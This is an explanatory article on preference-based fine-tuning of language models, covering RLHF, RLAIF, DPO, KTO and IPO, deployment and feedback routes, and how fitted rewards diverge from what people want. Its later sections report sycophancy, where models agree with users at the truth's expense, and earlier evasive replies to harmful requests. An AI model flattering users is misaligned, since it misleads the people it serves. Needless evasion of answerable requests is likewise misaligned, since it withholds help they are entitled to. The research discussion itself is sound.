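# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models, and whether deployed models keep learning from user feedback

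## How a language model is trained, released and updated

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements about which of several answers is better. Developers apply it to models that can already predict text, and most chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, have gone through some form of it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers and critics disagree about how far assistants learn from users as they talk, an idea encouraged by the method's use of opinions about answers and by the feedback buttons in chat products. They also disagree about whether a model still predicts text after this training. Both disputes depend on what changes in a model and when.

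### Tokens, weights and next-token training

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce an answer, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

The model calculates the probabilities by doing arithmetic on the input and its weights, which are numbers set during training. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples. A modern model has billions to trillions of weights, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a lecture by Lambert (2026), a researcher who has built several open models. A person can learn almost nothing from a single weight, but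 together the weights determine the probabilities the model gives for any input.

The weights begin as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large text collection and checks, at each position, what probability p the model gave to the token that came next. The loss at that position is −log p. If the text reads "The president of the United States in 2006 was George", the loss on "George" is about 3.0 in natural logarithms if the model gave it a probability of 5%, and about 0.5 if the model gave it 60%. The training program uses calculus to find which way a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. Lambert puts the usual amount of pretraining text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories select from a pool ten to twenty times as large.

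Developers track progress by averaging the same loss over text that they kept out of training, a measure called log-perplexity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. If those are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 45% or better. By OpenAI's account, this seemingly modest gain separates a fluent chatbot from systems with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

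Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida in the same year and a senator from Arizona, as a list on a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

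### From base model to chat model

Post-training is everything a developer does to the weights after pretraining. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same next-token loss as pretraining but on different text. The developer collects prompts paired with good answers, some written by people and others by existing models, and adjusts the weights to make each answer more probable given its prompt. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

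Supervised fine-tuning needs somebody to produce good answers, but it is often much easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, with one reply about the Apollo program and its "successful lunar landing" and another about people who built a special rocket. It is easy to pick the better reply but hard to write a formula for what makes it better. Preference training uses such choices. In RLHF, the developer trains a reward model on a large number of them so that it can score any answer. The language model then writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. AI judges now supply much of the feedback, and a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model.

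Some tasks can be scored without human preferences. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run the tests that a piece of code should pass, and the result serves as the reward. Tülu 3 named this method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular in 2025 with its R1 model. The method can take a lot of computing. The full reinforcement-learning run for Olmo 3.1, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, lasted about 28 days on 224 processors, and Lambert reports that results were still improving when the team had to stop.

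The order of the stages has become less fixed over time. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, set the classic sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning against the reward model. By Lambert's count, it used about 10,000 instruction examples, 100,000 preference judgements and 100,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and a million preference judgements, then finished with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DPO dominated open models in 2024, verifiable rewards and longer recipes became prominent in 2025, and much of the new work in 2026 trains models on tasks that involve many steps and tools. A reasonable default assumption is that a chat model from 2025 or 2026 went through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then training with verifiable rewards, though developers repeat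 and merge stages.

OpenAI merges them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a first-hand description of how the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It started from a base model, did supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, and then ran reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources at once. The company listed what it tries to capture in those signals: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer would be a weighted sum,

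total reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × safety + w₄ × user approval + …

where each w is a number that the developer chooses, unrelated to the weights inside the model. OpenAI published neither the numbers nor the exact formula, so the sum is only a sketch. It does show why a question such as "was this model trained on user feedback?" has no useful yes-or-no answer. User approval can be one term among many, and its effect depends on how heavily the developer counts it and on what the other terms reward.

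### Checkpoints, releases and fixed weights

Training changes the weights continually, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, as they go. A release is a checkpoint that the developer makes available to users. Developers go through a selection process before a release. OpenAI, for example, tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones in one candidate model, and then checks the candidate with automated evaluations, hands-on testing by staff, safety tests and a trial on a small share of users.

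A release usually has a name and a date. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a model identifier that programmers can request, a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and a commitment not to retire the model for at least a year. The model's training text ends at roughly the cutoff, so for later events the model depends on text that a person or search tool adds to its input. A model's name doesn't reliably show whether its weights have changed. Between May 2024 and the start of May 2025, OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o, each with new post-training, without changing the product's name.

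While a released model is in service, its weights normally stay the same. To answer a user, the computer reads the weights and does arithmetic with them. Changing the weights also requires a target answer or a reward, a calculation of how every weight contributed to the result, and a program that writes new values. The system that serves users does not need any of these. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, telling a model during a chat that it did a good job does not change its weights.

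Developers have reasons not to let a released model keep learning from its users. New training tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and Transformer reports that this is no less of a problem in large models. If a model updated on every reaction, hostile users could also sabotage it by teaching it racism, and enough well-meant updates could gradually undo its original training. The safe alternative is to retrain the model on the old and new material together, which is slow and expensive.

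There are experimental and commercial exceptions to this norm. A preprint of 16 November 2026 describes an experiment in which a model edited some of its 27 billion weights and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems, but The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication. The online loop, described below, is one of the commercial exceptions.

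### Four routes for one thumbs-down

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a bread recipe and gets the quantities in cups. She presses the thumbs-down button and types that she measures in grams. Her feedback could affect later answers in four ways, which differ in what changes, for whom and how soon.

| Route | What changes | For whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The text in the model's input | This user, in this conversation | The next answer |
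| Stored memory | A note that software adds to later inputs | This user's account | Later conversations, once the note exists |
| Training set | The weights of a later release | Everybody who uses that release | Weeks to months, if ever |
| Online loop | The weights of the model in service | Everybody who gets the new checkpoint | Hours |

A user can correct a chat model within a conversation because the model receives the conversation so far as one sequence of tokens each time it answers. Suppose a user asks for a recipe, gets it in cups, complains that she wanted grams and asks again. The input now contains her first request, the recipe in cups and her complaint. The model's weights haven't changed, but the complaint makes grams far more probable in the next answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. Clicking a feedback button affects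 the next answer only if the product adds the click to the input. In a new conversation without the earlier text, the same request may produce a recipe in cups again.

Memory features carry some of that text into later chats. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves details that the user asks it to keep or that look useful, and it also draws on past chats. It can use this information when it seems relevant to a new request. A note that this user bakes in grams would therefore affect a recipe she requests next month, but not other users' recipes. Anthropic's Claude also keeps such information in a database separate from the model's weights, according to Transformer. This separation makes the change easy to undo in principle, because the user can correct or delete the note, although she may also have to delete the original chat, which OpenAI stores separately. There is no similarly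 simple way to remove the influence of one rating from trained weights.

A complaint that enters a training set is no longer confined to the user's account and may affect the model's weights. A thumbs up or down matters more for training than it does within the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, either rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation around it, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule: the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from the user's ID, and may train models on it. Neither company promises that any particular rating will have an effect. OpenAI also excludes what its business customers type from training by default.

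If OpenAI uses the rating, it can do so in training or in choosing which model to release. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025, which the company withdrew within days, used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. OpenAI also tries candidate models on a small share of users and compares them partly by their ratings, so a rating can influence which model people get without being training data. Any effect takes a long time either way. Five major updates in a year means about one every ten weeks, and a stored conversation could contribute to a release much later than that. The new release is also unlikely to have learned that this user prefers grams. Her click is one among a great many, it does not show what was wrong with the answer, and any change it contributes to applies to every user of the new release, including those who prefer cups.

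The online loop shortens the wait to hours. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has described two such systems. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) covers Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Cursor turns accepted and rejected suggestions into rewards. Releasing a checkpoint and gathering enough reactions to it for another training step takes the company between an hour and a half and two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours for Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint for regressions and deploys it if the tests go well.

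In these products, the equivalent of a thumbs-down is usually something the programmer does anyway, such as ignoring a suggestion. The recipe user's click may not enter a loop of this kind. Jain called the approach unusual in September 2025, and wrote that most other providers trained on static datasets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. Even in Cursor's loop, a fixed checkpoint produces each answer, and the reaction to that answer can only affect a later one. Like the training-set route, the loop produces new weights for everybody, but it is faster and uses reactions to the current checkpoint or one very close to it, so each update is based on the model's recent behaviour.

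## What RLHF, RLAIF and DPO optimise

RLHF, RLAIF and DPO all use recorded preferences between answers to update a model's weights. All three train the model to give preferred answers more often while staying close to the starting model. They differ in who or what compares the answers and in how the comparisons are used to update the weights.

### From comparisons to a reward

Researchers trained software on human comparisons well before chat assistants existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed non-experts pairs of short clips of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. The program never had access to the real score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours.

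Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. They drew summaries from several sources, including the model in training, and asked people to pick the better of two. They then fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the language model to score well on it. The cycle can repeat with summaries from the improved model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Some of the prompts came from people who had tried earlier versions of the model, but the preferences came from labellers working for the project, who compared the answers.

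A comparison shows which answer won but doesn't give either one a score. To get scores, developers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), its reward, and assumes that the chance of a labeller preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(labeller prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

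Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the better answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Chess ratings predict results in the same way. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these chances unchanged, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with the rewards of other answers to that prompt. The formula also assumes that if 73% of labellers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% prefer A to C. Real groups of people don't always behave like this. If most people in a group prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of rewards can fit their preferences.

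The reward model is typically a copy of the supervised fine-tuned model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, with y_w the answer that won and y_l the one that lost, the training program lowers

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

This is the same −log p loss as in pretraining, except that p is now the probability the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scored the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if it scored them equally, and 1.31 if it scored the preferred response 1 point lower. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted probabilities approach the true ones with enough labels.

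### Reward minus a penalty

The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and its scores are reliable only for similar ones. A language model that simply maximised the score would soon produce answers unlike any the labellers saw, and might settle on a single high-scoring answer to each prompt. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is normally the supervised fine-tuned model with its weights frozen:

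maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers sampled from the model in training. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. The developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty. Researchers call the model in training a policy because, in this objective, it chooses outputs to obtain reward.

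Drawing a token is a discrete choice, so the training program can't differentiate this objective in the usual way. It uses reinforcement learning instead, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program subtracts β times the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. The program then makes tokens in better-than-expected answers more probable and tokens in worse-than-expected answers less probable, while limiting the size of each update. The training data is on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the current version of the model.

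The objective has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Since r(y) equals β log(exp(r(y)/β)), the reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves

−β Σ π(y) × log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator in this expression is almost a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), gives one:

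π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective can be written as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible π. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model's probability as the prior.

Suppose the person who asked for a bread recipe can get only three answers, with quantities in cups, in grams, or in both. The reference model is much more likely to give the answer in cups, but the labellers prefer the one in grams.

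| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum with β = 1 | Optimum with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups only | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Cups and grams | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Grams only | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With β at 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum of 2.15 gives the optimal probabilities. Halving β squares the factors, giving 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and raises the probability of grams to two thirds.

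With β at 1, the optimum gives an average reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, for a total of 0.767. Other choices do worse. Leaving the model unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, while always answering in grams gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.303, for a total of −0.303. At the optimum, the answer in grams has the highest reward but is not the most probable, because the reference model rarely gave it. If the reference model had given it a probability of zero, no reward could have raised that probability.

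The choice of β also determines how much training exaggerates a majority. If 60% of labellers prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 1.5^(1/β), which is 1.5 when β is 1 and about 58 when β is 0.1. With a small β, a modest majority among labellers can therefore make the model choose the preferred answer over the other almost every time.

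### DPO reaches for the same optimum without a reward model

RLHF needs several models and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both by turning the solution inside out. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal model:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

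Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt. It cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

In the recipe example with β at 1, the log-ratios between the optimal and reference probabilities are −0.77 for cups, 0.23 for both units and 1.23 for grams, so they rise in steps of 1, as the rewards do. With β at 0.5 they are −2.11, −0.11 and 1.89, and multiplying by β turns the steps of 2 back into steps of 1. Someone with only the two sets of probabilities and β could recover how much better the labellers thought one answer was than another.

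DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of the unknown optimum:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

DPO training runs the model being trained and a fixed reference model over two stored answers, without generating any text. It adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and adjusts the trained model's parameters by gradient descent. An answer's implicit reward is β log(π/π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give it. Each update pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the other's down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly. At the start of training, the two answers have equal implicit rewards and the pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight drops to 0.12 once the preferred answer leads by 2, and would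 be 0.88 if it trailed by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. In one test, GPT-2-large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO for any given KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The PPO models may have been weak baselines, at least in dialogue, where the researchers couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting that made a publicly available PPO model do better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training.

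PPO and DPO had the same objective in the film-review test but produced different results. With perfect optimisation, both would reach the same optimum, but a real training run can stop well short of it.

### Replacing the human labeller with a model

RLAIF keeps these formulas but uses a language model to make the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. The reward model then fits the AI's choices, and the rest of the procedure can stay the same.

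Anthropic's Constitutional AI (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known version. It was designed to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The researchers started with a model that had been trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to provoke harmful replies. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for instance, the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted it to say what was harmful about its answer and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated this several times, using principles drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution", and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

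For preference training, the fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the researchers asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which one better followed a principle. They trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning. People still supplied all the helpfulness labels and the roughly ten principles, which Bai and colleagues say were chosen in a fairly ad hoc way.

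Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. The training objective was the same, and part of the difference probably comes from a change in the preferences behind the labels and the evaluation. Crowdworkers on Anthropic's earlier project had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the assistant learned to be evasive. In the new comparison, crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

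*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI labellers more directly. AI labels gave results comparable to human labels on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. RLAIF also improved on a supervised fine-tuned model when the labeller was no larger than the model being trained, and even when the labeller was the same checkpoint that training started from. A model can apparently recognise better answers than it usually gives. Skipping the reward model and having an existing language model score responses during reinforcement learning worked better than the paper's standard RLAIF.

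However, AI judges' preferences can differ from people's. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With a simple prompt, it preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time. Adding a question about concision to the prompt raised this to 54%, closer to the 58% for human judges. Yet in individual comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. An AI judge can therefore seem as reliable as a person in individual comparisons and still have a consistent bias, which the objective rewards like any other preference.

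Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers also use the models that choose between two answers to evaluate finished systems and, more recently, to score answers against rubrics. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. The judge's score can then serve directly as the reward, without fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pairs. Developers can also use a small set of good human labels to correct a large set of biased AI labels, with methods covered in the 2026 review.

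### Learning from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down

The recipe user's thumbs-down doesn't fit any of the losses so far. She rated one answer, and there is no second answer for it to win or lose against. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a loss for such single labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO compares an answer's log-ratio, log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], with a reference point z₀, and uses a different loss depending on the label:

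- for a good answer, λ_D × [1 − σ(β(log-ratio − z₀))]
- for a bad answer, λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − log-ratio))]

The reference point, z₀, is the KL divergence between the model in training and the reference model. In the recipe example with β at 1, the optimal model has a KL divergence of 0.30 and a log-ratio of 1.23 for the grams answer. With both λ values at 1, a thumbs-up on that answer would give a loss of 0.28 and a thumbs-down a loss of 0.72. The reference point discourages the model from raising the probability of good answers only by drifting away from the reference model in general, because z₀ then rises too and the loss doesn't improve. Calculating z₀ exactly would require slow sampling, so the training program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

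Users may click one button much more often than the other, and adjusting the two λ values can compensate for this imbalance. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good answers a total weight between 1 and 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, each good answer would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. When they discarded up to 90% of the good answers for a model with 7 billion parameters and adjusted the λ values, KTO still did better than DPO trained on the full set.

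KTO also outperformed DPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO on the same data, and it still scored 50.0% when trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair. In a separate test on human-written conversations, KTO with one answer per prompt won 63% of comparisons with a reference answer, against 60% for DPO, but the margins of error overlap.

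These results are only indirect evidence about thumbs data. In most of the experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues took preference pairs and labelled the winner good and the loser bad, which they call a naive assumption. An answer that lost to an excellent one may still be acceptable to a user. Ratings in a chat product also come only from users who choose to click, and the experiments don't reproduce that. Thumbs data can also be used without KTO, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update, which used it as a reward signal in reinforcement learning.

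KTO also has a different objective from RLHF. It maximises an estimate of how much people value answers, and an example has little effect once its log-ratio is very far from the reference point in either direction. This protects the model from mislabelled examples, but it can also keep the model from learning hard but correct ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for single labels and for noisy or contradictory pairs, and expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs.

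### When DPO and RLHF come apart

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the training data measure those preferences accurately. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each pair of answers has only a few labels. Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer in grams to one in cups, and three of them label the pair. All three choose grams just over half the time, and the preference for grams in the data is then 100%. When a pair has only one label, the preference in the data is always 100% for one answer.

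When one answer is always preferred to another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. At the optimum, the losing answer then has zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the model close to the reference model. The DPO loss for a pair keeps falling as the odds of the preferred answer over the other increase. With β at 0.1, reducing the loss to 0.01 means multiplying the reference model's odds by about 10²⁰.

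RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model protects against it by fitting the labels imperfectly. The developer limits how extreme the rewards can become. A pair on which all the labellers agreed might therefore get a reward difference of 3, and with β at 1 the odds would change by a factor of about 20. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can stop training early.

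Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), changes what counts as an improvement. RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of being preferred, and on that scale going from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises the plain probability of being preferred, minus the same KL penalty. For a single pair, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss as

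IPO loss = (log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the role of β. With τ at 0.1, the target is a difference of 5 between the log-ratios, which changes the odds by a factor of about 148. Going past the target raises the loss again. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), IPO avoided overfitting in a synthetic choice problem where DPO was prone to it. That test is far simpler than training a language model. A fixed target also has a cost: if the reference model thought the worse answer more than 148 times as likely, IPO can reach a loss of zero with the ranking still wrong.

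Neither DPO nor IPO directly controls answers that are missing from the pairs. Suppose the dataset compares only cups with both units. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of those two answers, not on how much probability is left for grams. With β at 1, the optimum of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 (grams last) has the same loss as a model that gives roughly 0.03, 0.04 and 0.93. The RLHF objective is 0.77 for the optimum and about −0.02 for the other model, because its penalty covers everything the model writes. In this example the extra probability goes to a good answer, but the DPO loss would be the same if that answer were nonsense. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the KL divergence can grow without limit under IPO when answers are missing from the pairs.

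This is why theoretical guarantees for DPO require data that cover the answers of every model training might produce (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). The paper's method trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers on which they agree. In a simplified setting, it needs data that cover the answers of only one good model. RLHF only partly avoids this problem, because its reward model can also be wrong about answers that nobody compared.

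DPO can even make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the cups answer from 0.60 to 0.06 and that of the preferred answer, which gives both units, from 0.30 to 0.15. With β at 1, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.18, because the probability of the cups answer fell tenfold while that of the preferred answer only halved. The remaining 0.79 goes to answers outside the pair. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier theoretical work in which DPO often drives the probability of even preferred answers close to zero. Such a fall isn't always a fault. In the recipe example with β at 0.5, the answer with both units falls from 0.30 to 0.27 at the exact optimum because a better answer becomes more likely.

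Yang and colleagues also object that if the reference model gives a much higher probability to the worse answer, the DPO loss can fall while that answer remains more likely, because the loss measures only the gain over the reference model. They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the reference model is not too far wrong. The effect is real, but it seems to occur in both methods. With β at 2, the RLHF optimum for the recipe gives cups a probability of 0.44 and grams 0.20, even though labellers prefer grams. Yang and colleagues accept this in RLHF as the right trade-off between reward and penalty. The DPO derivation still holds in this case, because the log-ratios recover the correct reward difference of 2. Their result is therefore better evidence that a strong KL penalty can preserve a reference model's errors than that DPO has a different optimum.

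### What the objectives leave out

The truth of an answer can affect these objectives only through the preference labels. Their other inputs are the prompts, the answers, a reference model and settings such as β. Rafailov and colleagues introduce DPO with the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise it, but shouldn't repeat it as true in half of its answers. Preference training helps if the labellers recognise the mistake. If most of them share it, answers that repeat it get the higher reward, and training with the same objective makes the mistake more common. AI labellers can be wrong too, so using them doesn't remove the problem. A developer who wants to reward correctness needs a separate signal, such as a check against a known solution.

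The RLHF, RLAIF and DPO objectives average over prompts in a training set and treat each prompt as a separate problem with one answer and one reward or label. They have no term for anything that happens after release, such as what the user asks next, whether she comes back, or how the answer changes her later ratings. To use what happens after release, a developer has to turn it into new prompts, labels or rewards and train again.

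## How the fitted preferences differ from what people want

RLHF trains a model to give answers that score higher on a fitted reward, so flaws in the reward can end up in the answers. The reward merges the judgements of people who disagree, repeats the labellers' mistakes, and becomes unreliable for answers unlike those in its training data. DPO learns from the same labels and has similar problems.

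### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose a group of people compares three answers to a request for a bread recipe. Of the group, 60% bake in grams and rank the answer in grams (A) first, the answer with both units (B) second and the answer in cups (C) last. The other 40% bake in cups and rank B first, C second and A last.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
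|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grams only | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: both units | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: cups only | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

For example, a majority of people might prefer response A to response B, even though B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins only 60%. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. It then predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy's odds of producing B rather than A are about 21 times the reference model's.

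*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward fitted in this way ranks answers by the average share of comparisons they win. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It covers every case of hidden context, which is anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. In the recipe example, the hidden context is the units each person uses, but it could also be the instructions a labeller received or a lapse of attention.

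B is arguably a good result here, since nobody ranks it last and everyone can bake from it. But the ranking depends on which answers are in the dataset. Without any comparisons involving C, the same people's labels would put A ahead of B by 0.41. The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the gram users claimed to like C better than B, A would win 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%, so the gram users would get their first choice.

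A comparison also doesn't record how much better one answer is than another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information makes 80% of users worse off by one unit and the other 20% better off by 20 units. Including it gives an average benefit of 3.2 units, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. They proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. The Borda ranking matches the average benefit if the hidden differences act like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The problem is therefore most serious when identifiable groups need different things.

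### Labellers reward what convinces them

Even labellers who agree with each other can be wrong. One much-studied error is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's views at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) looked for its source in 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the labeller chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and labellers also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

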